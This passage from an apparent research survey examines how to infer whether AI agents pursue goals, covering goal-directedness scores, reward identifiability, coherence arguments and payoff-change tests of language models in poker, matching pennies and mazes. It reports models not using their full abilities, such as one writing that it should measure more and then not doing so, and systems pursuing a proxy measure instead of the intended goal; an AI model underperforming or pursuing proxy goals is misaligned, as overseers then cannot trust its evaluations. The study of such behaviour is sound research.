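GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

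where R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_able is what the model would achieve by making full use of its abilities. If random choices build towers averaging 15 cm, the model's abilities should give 17.4 cm and its actual towers average 16.8 cm, then GD is 1.8/2.4, or 0.75.

Estimating R_able is the difficult part. The researchers gave models toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high and an instrument whose readings had a typical error of 10%. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, and it could measure each block as often as it liked. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated the tower task by adding the errors from that test to the true block heights and stacking the two blocks that seemed tallest. R_able is the average height of the simulated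 towers.

In a second task, the model had to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers. During that task, 20% of its actions went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of these. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of them far behind today's best.

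Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, even with at most five blocks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built poor towers without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them.

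Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

This method gives better evidence about effort than a win rate does, but it assumes that a model tries at least as hard on the small tests as on the large task. It also measures only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may have a habit of giving short answers, or may have learned in training to finish quickly. A score of 1 doesn't rule out imitation either, since a model that copied conscientious people would also measure each block several times.

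Bad moves can also come from a wrong picture of the board. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B walk through mazes to a marked square. They used probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations and checked its mistakes against the reconstruction. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be coincidence, because there are only four directions and two may be equally good. Changing the activations in a single layer did not change the model's moves, so the researchers have not shown that the reconstructed map guides those moves. Still, a score based on the real maze may underrate a model that chooses well given an inaccurate picture of it.

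In the same experiments, the model also made a mistake that looks more like imitation. When a maze had a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. A player that cared only about the target would have no reason to prefer those moves. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

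### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern goals that a system cannot affect. If a mouse is on a grid with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. A stone that wanted cheese could do nothing to get it. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes, so every route counts as perfectly pursuing the black hole.

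MEG gives all these cases a score of zero, because a system can't be goal-directed towards something it has no influence on. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally directed at the cheese. But that result is reasonable if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does. When no move makes a difference, an observer can't learn from the moves what the player wants. This is common in games. A Diplomacy player who will lose whatever they order gives no sign of wanting to win, and neither does a chess network choosing among moves it rates as equally certain wins. An observer should give those moves no weight and look at positions where the choice matters. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' allowance for ability could help with these cases, but if nothing the player does matters, R_able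 equals R_random and the score becomes zero divided by zero.

A harder objection is that the same behaviour fits endlessly many goals, some more specific than others. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. In Diplomacy, France's capture of Munich fits the goals of winning, winning this year and humiliating Germany. Theorems on inferring rewards from behaviour confirm that the problem is general.

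Experimenters can still narrow the list by swapping the cheese for another food or moving it. The target areas in MacDermott and colleagues' experiment show that a score can favour a narrower goal over a broader one when the two predict different moves. If two goals predict the same moves in every situation that will arise, choosing between them makes no practical difference to an opponent, but it matters to someone who wants to put the player in a new situation, where the goals may predict different moves.

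The objection most relevant to games concerns players who predict one another. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice on the grid, where they choose directions at the same time. If they compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the simple causal diagram behind MEG becomes a loop. A mouse that heads away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

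Researchers can avoid the loop by fixing the other players' policies. If the opponents are a pool of programs that don't learn during the games, they are part of the environment, and every move has a definite expected result. The programs that play Diplomacy also use an approximation, sampling likely orders for their rivals. Neither method fully accounts for people who notice what a player is doing and adjust.

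Poker poses a further difficulty even when the opponents are fixed. Suppose a sound strategy bluffs with a certain weak hand one time in three and otherwise gives up. Against an opponent who also plays soundly, the two choices earn the same on average, since otherwise the player would do better by always making the more profitable one. π_β therefore gives each choice a probability of 50% at every β, and the decision adds nothing to the MEG score, even though the player bluffs exactly as often as it should. The goal of winning chips does explain that frequency, but only because of how opponents would respond if the player bluffed more or less often.

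Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the player can identify its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that different networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. The experiment is weak evidence for this broad conclusion, because the classifier was given only raw weights. In the Sokoban studies, researchers read plans from one network's activations and changed its route by editing those activations, which didn't require all networks to represent goals in the same way.

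Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. Much of this is compatible with Dennett, who also held that two interpretations of the same system might predict it equally well. Once an observer has specified the goal, the alternatives and the set of games, how well the goal predicts the moves is a fact that other observers can check. A claim that a model "is goal-directed" is incomplete without those details, much as a player's rating is incomplete without the pool of opponents it was based on.

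## Why the same moves fit many goals

Even if a player chooses every move to advance a goal, its games may not reveal what that goal is, because different goals can require exactly the same moves. Still more goals could fit those moves if the observer doesn't know how well the player plays.

### From play back to reward

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function, a rule that gives the reward in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from a policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first considered players whose play is optimal, and found that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. One of these functions gives zero reward everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because they all earn the same amount.

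In the simplest version, the player moves among a finite number of situations. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from each situation to every other, under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the player can expect from each situation onwards. The condition therefore means that the player would never gain by taking action a for one turn and then returning to its policy.

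If two reward functions meet this condition, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one. They also preferred small rewards that are zero in most situations, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These preferences select one reward, but they are not evidence that the player has it.

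Many goals can still fit a player's moves, however many games of the same kind we watch. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations, and finds that multiple reward functions often fit equally well even when the data is unlimited.

### Paying for centres now or at the end

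Suppose a Diplomacy player starts with 3 supply centres, then has 5, then 4 and finally 8. If it receives a point for each centre it gains and loses a point for each centre it loses, its rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5. A second player with the same results gets points only at the end, one for each centre it has gained overall, and also receives 8 − 3 = 5. The intermediate counts cancel in every possible game, so the two ways of scoring always give the same total and the same best play, even though an observer who knew the rewards might call the first player greedy for territory and the second patient.

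Part of the self-play DipNet's reward came from gaining and losing centres. If early and late rewards counted equally, this part depended only on how many centres the network finished with. It therefore gave the network an incentive to finish with more centres, even when the extra ones didn't affect who won, but none to take a centre it would soon lose.

Designers often add intermediate payments to make learning faster, a technique called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, show that the best policy stays the same if the extra payment for moving from situation s to situation s′ has the form

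F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, called the potential, can be any score for situations. They also show that other extra payments can change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

Their result concerns a single player, but Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) prove in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that such extra rewards also leave the equilibria of a game with several players unchanged. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In their version, Φ is zero once the game is over, so a player who has collected points for centres loses them at the end. With γ = 1, the player in the example receives 2 − 1 + 4 − 8 = −3 in extra rewards, and would receive −3 in any other game that it started with 3 centres. If its only other reward is for victory, its best play is the same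 as that of a player who cares only about victory.

The factor γ matters when later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, plain rewards for changes in the centre count are worth 2 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.34 to the first player. If the count had instead gone from 3 centres to 7, then 8, and stayed there, these rewards would be worth 4 + 0.9 = 4.9. The second player's final reward is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 either way. The first player therefore has a reason to expand early and the second does not, so their play could reveal the difference.

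Rewards that give different totals can still lead to the same play. *ARMS* (2026) proves that when nothing depends on chance, two reward functions have the same best policies if they rank all courses of play in the same order. If the rankings match for every player, the equilibria are the same too. When chance is involved, such rewards can lead to different play. Suppose one player values its final gain in centres and another values the square of that gain. Both prefer 8 to 5 and 5 to 0. Offered a certain gain of 5 or an even chance of 0 or 8, the first takes the certain 5 because the gamble averages 4, while the second gambles because the squares average 32 and the certain gain is worth 25.

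These results concern best play, and real players fall short of it. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping can improve or worsen trained players' performance even though it doesn't change the equilibria. A difference in how two networks play therefore doesn't prove that their training rewarded different things. Two networks whose rewards have the same best play might still play differently because one had more frequent feedback.

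### Bad at winning or good at losing

Few players play optimally, and allowing for mistakes makes it much harder to infer a player's goal from its moves. Suppose a chess player keeps reaching positions in which one move gives a 60% chance of winning and another gives 20%, with no draws. The player chooses the second move 90% of the time. It may want to win but play badly, perhaps because it has wrongly learned that queen sacrifices usually work, or it may want to lose and play quite well.

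The formula π_β from the previous section, which gives better actions a higher probability as β grows, fits both accounts equally well. For a player who wants to lose, β = 5.5 gives the worse move a probability of 90%. For a player who wants to win, β = −5.5 gives that move the same probability, because reversing the signs of both the goal and β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Requiring β to be positive assumes that the player's choices generally serve its goal, which is part of what an observer wants to find out.

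Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the difficulty is. They divide a player into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the player's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees at most the policy π and looks for a pair that satisfies

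p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. One example is a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. A grandmaster's games are therefore compatible with the grandmaster wanting to lose, wanting to move knights as often as possible, or wanting nothing.

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, would be the usual reason for rejecting such a planner as an explanation, but it does not rule the planner out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can have a much shorter program than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs need a program only slightly longer than the policy's, so they are always among the simplest that fit. One combines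 the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a human is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. They give reasons for this but no proof, and the claim may not hold for a chess engine. The shortest description of an engine's policy is probably its search procedure plus the goal of checkmate, so the true account may be about as simple as the absurd ones.

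Preferring simpler explanations still doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If planner p with reward R fits the policy, so does reward −R with a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then does what p would do. The two reversals cancel and add very little to the program's length. So "it wants to win and searches for good moves" is hardly simpler than "it wants to lose and always does the opposite of what would help it lose".

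Mistakes of this kind could lead anyone who acts on the inferred goal to serve the player badly. Whatever a helper does on the player's behalf, at least one reward function that fits the observations would make it fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Watching the player in more environments may not help, because the planner may be equally perverse in all of them.

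People nevertheless judge one another's goals every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, and that these did not come from observation alone. Chess spectators, for instance, assume that tournament players want to win and that they blunder out of haste or ignorance.

Assuming human motives and weaknesses is riskier with a trained network, which may have neither. But researchers, unlike spectators, can examine how a program works. They can see from Diplodocus's search code that it favours orders with high predicted scores, so they do not need to infer from its moves whether it is trying to raise or lower its score. The proof concerns what can be inferred from a policy and a preference for simplicity, so it does not rule out using evidence about how a system works.

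### Whether competent players must have utility functions

Another argument starts from general competence rather than trying to identify a particular goal. Suppose a player in a bargaining game would give up a point to swap a hat for a book, another to swap the book for a ball, and another to swap the ball for the hat. After three swaps, it has its hat back and three fewer points. It would have done better to refuse every trade. Decision theorists call a strategy dominated if another strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation.

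Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this. According to these arguments, a player who does not act as if maximising the expected value of some utility function is liable to follow dominated strategies. Highly competent players would avoid such strategies, so observers should be able to describe them as utility maximisers. From this, some writers on AI conclude that highly capable systems will pursue goals.

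Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, rejects that last step because any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* constructs such a function by ranking the history that the player actually produced above every other history. For example, a player that twitches at random maximises a function that gives 1 to those exact twitches and 0 to everything else. The trader with the hat also makes no mistake if it values going round the circle. An essay by Katja Grace for AI Impacts compares this to an airline boasting that it has taken a passenger's money, which would not worry passengers who cared about the journey.

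Shah's point is logically correct. If utility can depend on every detail of a history, then any behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying that a player maximises one can't distinguish goal pursuit from habit or imitation.

Some critics reply that utility should depend only on simple outcomes, such as who wins. That restriction gives the claim content. Suppose a player faces ten separate positions, in each of which one move wins immediately and the other loses immediately. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose, and each is optimal under some utility function over whole histories. If only winning and losing count, and the player is not indifferent between them, only always winning or always losing can be optimal. Similarly, if only final goods and points count, and more points are better, no utility function makes the circle of trades optimal.

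This reply works, but it depends mostly on the restriction, which the coherence theorems do not provide. In games, the best argument for the restriction is that when reward depends on the result, a model that habitually gives up resources to end up back where it started will usually earn less reward, so training will tend to remove the habit. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disputes Shah's conclusion, arguing that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, which can exist without a strict logical link.

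Considering only goals about outcomes can also be too narrow. A language model might keep its promises in Diplomacy even when a betrayal would gain it two supply centres. An observer who allowed only goals about the final result would count this as a mistake. But the model might value how it plays as well as how the game ends, and a utility function could include both. The observer needs to know more than how one kind of game usually goes to tell whether the model made a mistake or acted on such a value.

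### Changing the maze

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments in which a player acts. In one of their examples, a player always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. The player may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and prefer shortest paths that pass through y. Its behaviour in this maze fits both explanations.

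Moving the walls can distinguish between the possible goals. In a second maze, the player's path shows that it values y. In a third, it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 20%, seven extra steps reduce it to about 21% of its original value, so y must be worth at least about 21% as much as x.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains in every environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each never changes the best policy, but Amin and Singh treat this as only a choice of units. No number of experiments can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, so they set that case aside. In their setting, reward depends only on the situation the player reaches, and they prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment can remove all the other ambiguity.

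Their method first finds the best and worst situations by offering choices between pairs. It then compares each remaining situation with a gamble between those two. In Diplomacy, for example, it would offer a player a choice between a certain draw and a gamble that wins with probability p and otherwise loses. If the player accepts the gamble at p = 50% but refuses it at 25%, a draw is worth between 25% and 50% of the distance from a loss to a win. Each further offer halves that range, so ten offers are enough to measure the value of a draw to within a thousandth of the distance.

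One experiment can present a separate choice in every situation, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of situations and ε is the permitted error. Real experimenters have less control over the choices they present. Amin and Singh also simulated players in mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

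The proof assumes that the player acts optimally in every environment, which is how it avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result. If a player always chose the worst option for itself, the method would infer the opposite of its true reward. The method also cannot distinguish the two undiscounted payment schedules for Diplomacy centres, because their totals agree however the experimenter changes the map.

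### What many goals reveal about knowledge

An observer who already knows the goals can work out something else from a player's choices, namely what the player has learned about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can take on many goals, including sequences of up to n sub-goals. They assume that the agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. From such an agent's policy alone, an observer can calculate the probability P that an action leads from one situation to another, with an error of at most

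√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 50% and δ is 10%, the error is at most about 11 percentage points for sequences of 51 sub-goals and 5 points for sequences of 201. So longer goals require a more accurate model of the environment, even if the agent often fails.

The observer extracts the agent's model of the game by giving it either-or goals. Suppose the agent must choose between the goal of an attack succeeding at most k times in 100 attempts and the goal of it succeeding more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely one. If its choice changes when k passes 30, its policy contains the information that the attack works about 30% of the time.

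Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover these probabilities, even partially, from agents that are only good at goals about the next step. In a simulation with 20 situations and 5 actions, their method also worked reasonably well on agents that were good on average but failed completely at some goals. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

This result is stronger than the claim that a player acts as if it had beliefs and a utility function. Richens and colleagues point out that one can attribute both even to a policy that picks actions at random, which requires no knowledge. Their theorem shows that one can recover facts about the real environment from the agent's policy, which could not reflect them so accurately by luck.

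A chess program that can only try to win does not meet the theorem's conditions, however strong it is. A language model might come closer, since a user can ask it to win, to draw, to lose quickly or to give up both rooks before winning. Good results across a wide range of such requests would show that its policy contains an accurate model of how the game works. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, they would not show that the language model uses this knowledge to plan. They also would not show which goal it would pursue without instructions. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole situation, which is true of chess but not poker. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with hidden information.

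### Predicting a player in a new situation

Observers who know a player's goal and skill may still be unable to predict its choices in other settings. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where observers have watched it. They then ask which actions observers can rule out in a new environment.

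Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Among ordinary patients, treatment A has a good result 40% of the time and treatment B 60%, so the system prefers B. Doctors now want to use it for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. The system could hold either of two sets of beliefs that agree perfectly about ordinary patients. Under one, fixing the blood pressure changes the success rates to 20% for A and 80% for B, and under the other, to 80% for A and 40% for B. Both sets fit the system's record, so nobody can tell from that record which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

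The system's estimate of B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points without the record, which narrows it to between −40 and +80. The narrower range still includes both positive and negative numbers, so observers can't rule out either treatment. And if the system learns only that something about its environment has changed, without learning how, observers can never use its past behaviour to rule out any action.

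Uncertainty about the goal widens the range of possible values for B's advantage. Suppose the system now pursues its own measure of health, which is met in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure is met. The lower limit on B's advantage then falls from −40 to −64 points. If observers know nothing about how the two measures are related, they can learn nothing about the choice from the record. The same problem arises with a Diplomacy player that has learned to value supply centres instead of victory.

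Observations from several environments tighten the limits, because each new environment can rule out some beliefs that fit the others. In the medical case, a trial that held a few patients' blood pressure fixed would show how well each treatment works for them. If the system learned from that trial too, observers could predict its choice of treatment.

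## Changing the payoffs, the rules or the opponents

To find out why a player makes its moves, an experimenter can create a situation in which goal pursuit and imitation predict different moves. The tournament that suddenly scored draws above wins is one example. A counterfactual test changes one feature of a game, such as its payoffs, and checks whether play changes as goal pursuit predicts. Amin and Singh used such experiments to measure what an optimal player values. The tests below address the more basic question of whether a player's moves depend on the payoffs at all.

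The test works only if the new payoffs make a different action best and the training data contains no games played for those payoffs. Doubling every payoff, renaming the pieces or rotating the board leaves the best move the same apart from its new name or direction, so a player whose choices change in any other way is responding to something other than the outcome.

### A bigger pot in one-card poker

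Kuhn poker is small enough for us to work out the predictions exactly. The deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players antes *a* chips into the pot and receives one card. The first player can check or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player can call by adding a chip, or fold and lose the ante. After a check, the second player can also check, or bet one chip, in which case the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

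If the first player bets, the second player should always call with the king and always fold the jack. Only the queen is a hard decision, because it beats a bluff with the jack but loses to the king. Let c be the probability of calling with the queen.

If c is too low, the first player can profit by bluffing with every jack. If c is too high, the first player will stop bluffing, and the second player's calls will only lose chips to kings. In equilibrium, c has to make the first player indifferent between bluffing with the jack and checking. A jack that checks loses the ante, since it can't win a showdown. A jack that bets faces a king half the time, which calls, and a queen half the time, which calls with probability c. Indifference therefore requires

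½ × [−(a + 1)] + ½ × [−c(a + 1) + (1 − c)a] = −a,

which gives

c = (2a − 1)/(2a + 1).

With an ante of 1, the second player should call with the queen one time in three. With an ante of 2, the second player should call three times in five, because the larger pot makes bluffing more tempting. A bluff still risks one chip, but to break even it now needs to work only one time in five instead of one in three.

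The second player is the better one to test in the standard game. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that player has only one equilibrium strategy, while the first player has a range of them, bluffing with anything from none to a third of its jacks.

Suppose a network has cloned sound players in games with an ante of 1, and the ante is then raised to 2. If the network ignores the change, it will keep calling with the queen one time in three. A first player who notices can bluff with every jack and gain an average of two-thirds of a chip each time, compared with checking. A second player who is trying to win chips from a capable opponent should call three times in five. If the network does this, about 31 decisions with the queen would typically favour that rate over a fixed one in three by 100 to one.

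Doubling the bet along with the ante is a useful check. Only the ratio between them matters, so the calling rate should return to one in three. A player that calls more when the numbers are larger would pass the first test but fail this one.

Changing the opponent can give even clearer predictions. The rate of three in five protects against an opponent who would exploit any other rate. A player who wants chips should always fold the queen against someone who bets every king and never bluffs. It should always call with the queen against someone who also bets every jack. A fixed imitator calls one time in three against both. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a player trained to exploit weak opponents. In tests on Kuhn poker and the slightly larger Leduc hold'em, it earned more than a baseline player against every weak opponent. But a network could learn a separate habit for each type of opponent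 it trains against, so an unfamiliar type makes a better test.

### Language models at poker

In tests from the first half of 2026, language models still lost to near-equilibrium players in full-sized poker. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against a program that approximates equilibrium. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 20. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136, more than the 65 lost by a player who folds at every opportunity. For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 per 100 hands.

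These losses measure only part of a player's distance from equilibrium. Provost and colleagues distinguish between actions that a sound player would never choose and sound actions chosen at the wrong frequencies. Only the first kind of error lowers a player's expected score against an opponent who plays a fixed equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random. For the same reason, an experimenter can't tell from the score whether a player in Kuhn poker has adjusted how often it calls with the queen to suit a larger ante. The experimenter has to record the calling rate or use an opponent who adapts.

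The models' frequencies were poor. When the other player opened with a bet, GPT-5.3 raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an observant opponent could tell what a raise meant. Provost and colleagues think the models try to maximise the expected value of the hand they hold, without considering the other hands they might have held. If so, the models are pursuing a goal but leaving out part of the calculation, and their distance from equilibrium is not evidence of mere copying.

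Their training data may also be partly responsible. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) points out that public writing about poker is mostly advice about particular hands, while equilibrium play depends on frequencies across all the hands a player could hold. A model can therefore give a plausible reason for a bet and still bet too often.

A similar imbalance appears in Kuhn poker. *Skill Issue* (2026) reports that Gemma, a small open model from Google, bet the king at least 92.2% of the time but almost never bluffed with the jack. In the standard game, a player who bets kings that often should bluff with about 31% of jacks. An opponent holding the queen could safely fold when Gemma bet, because Gemma nearly always had the king. The researchers also translated the game, which should not affect how a player bets, but Gemma bet the queen 41.6% of the time in Malay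 and 63.3% in Hebrew. Betting the queen achieves little in any language, because an opponent with the jack folds and an opponent with the king calls.

A model can also play badly because it is confused. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four, with two more fours among the shared cards, but wrote that it had a king and a queen. A model that misreads its cards may fail a counterfactual test even if it is trying to win. Their harness, which describes the situation and supplies advice written by expert players, cut GPT-5.5's losses from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. But the advice includes fixed tables of how often to play each starting hand with a particular number of chips. If the organisers changed the antes, a model that followed the tables exactly would behave like the fixed imitator.

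Copying expert reasoning has similar limits. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, trained a model on about 5,000 examples that paired near-equilibrium moves with explanations in a professional's style, and then with reinforcement learning. The model's explanations became more expert-like, but its calculations and play remained inadequate. In their tests of older models, the stated reasoning sometimes contradicted the move. For example, a small model correctly concluded that its hand was weak and it should fold, then raised.

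### Raising one player's prize

Matching pennies allows a simpler test of how models respond to stakes. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses a version in which one player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and Column wants to mismatch. In one set of games, Row receives $10 for any mismatch, $20 for matching on Bottom and Right, and $20, $40 or $80 for matching on Top and Left, depending on the game. Column's prizes stay the same throughout.

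Raising Row's prize should not change Row's equilibrium strategy, because Row has to keep Column indifferent and Column's prizes have not changed. Row should choose Top half the time in all three games. Column should choose Left with probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, so that Row cannot profit by always choosing Top.

Foster tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they could reason before answering, all six chose Top more often as their own prize grew, reaching 95% to 99.7% with the largest prize. In Column's role, most chose Left less often when Row's prize first rose but hardly reacted to the second increase.

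A model that had only memorised the rule "choose at random in matching pennies" would not have changed its choices as Row, so the test rules out that habit. But in the human experiment on which Foster based the game, 96% of participants also chose Top when the prize was largest, so a model that imitates people would make the same choices as these models did.

Goal pursuit can also explain the choice. A player who wants money and assumes that Column is equally likely to choose Left or Right would pick Top, which has an expected payoff of $45, compared with $15 for Bottom. That player's mistake is overlooking how Column will respond to the large prize. A model could therefore care about money and still fail to play the equilibrium, though the prizes here were imaginary and the prompt didn't tell the models to maximise them.

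At the smallest prize, the two actions looked equally good to Row, and the models nearly always chose whichever one the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies. Foster had varied the order, so the average came out at 50%, exactly as the equilibrium predicts. Anyone who saw only the average might have thought the model was randomising deliberately.

The models also had trouble randomising on purpose. In a separate task with no opponent, Foster gave them the exact probability for choosing each letter. None could follow these probabilities reliably without help, but a tool that supplied random numbers improved their accuracy sharply. A model playing Kuhn poker could therefore correctly calculate that it should call three times in five and then call every time. An experimenter can separate the ability to calculate the probability from the ability to randomise by asking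 for the probability or by providing such a tool.

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number should have no effect, and in Foster's games a tenfold increase changed no model's average choices by more than 4.4 percentage points. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told five models to minimise their total penalty, had them play 10,000 ten-round games, and multiplied the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

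Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. Each prompt also described the model as either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was greater than 1, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when described as cooperative.

These results are hard to reconcile with a player that cares only about minimising its penalty. Han and colleagues note that the prediction of no change assumes such a player, while the prompt's story about a criminal interrogation may bring in other considerations. People also react to the size of the stakes, so the results fit imitation too, but they do show that one set of payoffs is not enough to establish how cooperative a model is.

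### Familiar games under unfamiliar names

Changing the rules can show whether a player is recalling a known game or working out how to play, but a drop in strength is weak evidence about the player's aim. The chess network that played worse from shuffled starting positions may have been trying just as hard to win.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four older language models the rules of 35 games in a formal logical language. In some versions they kept the rules the same but replaced meaningful names, such as "cell" and "capture", with numbered terms, unrelated dictionary words or random strings. The models had to list legal moves or work out the position after a series of moves, but they did not play to win.

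With the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a completely correct position after five moves in 73.4% of cases. This fell to 64.3% with random strings and 52.3% with dictionary words, whose ordinary meanings may have been distracting. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 38.9% to 7.9% with random strings and 1.4% with dictionary words. Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild, which is fair for Gemini but not for GPT-OSS. Gemini's results show that a model can follow rules without recognising the game, though GPT-OSS depended heavily on familiar words.

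Some mistakes came from following the expected rules instead of the stated ones. In a farming game, the written rules did not require players to give up their old goods when they acquired a different type, but models simulated the game as if this were required. When asked to look for errors in the rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission, so it could notice the difference but had not acted on it.

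Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a complete and correct list of legal moves in only 15% of chess positions. If a model with this limitation kept playing normal chess after an experimenter reversed the winning condition to test its goals, the reason might be that it hadn't worked out what the new rules allowed. Testers can check for this by first asking the model to state the rules, list its legal moves and say which result now counts as a win.

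### Moving the target in a maze

Arghal and colleagues ran maze experiments that combined changes that should affect a model's moves with changes that should not. The model saw the whole maze as text and moved one step at a time. The researchers used square grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze with no loops. They generated ten mazes for each combination and ran the model ten times in each, for 3,000 runs in all. A run ended in failure if it took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route.

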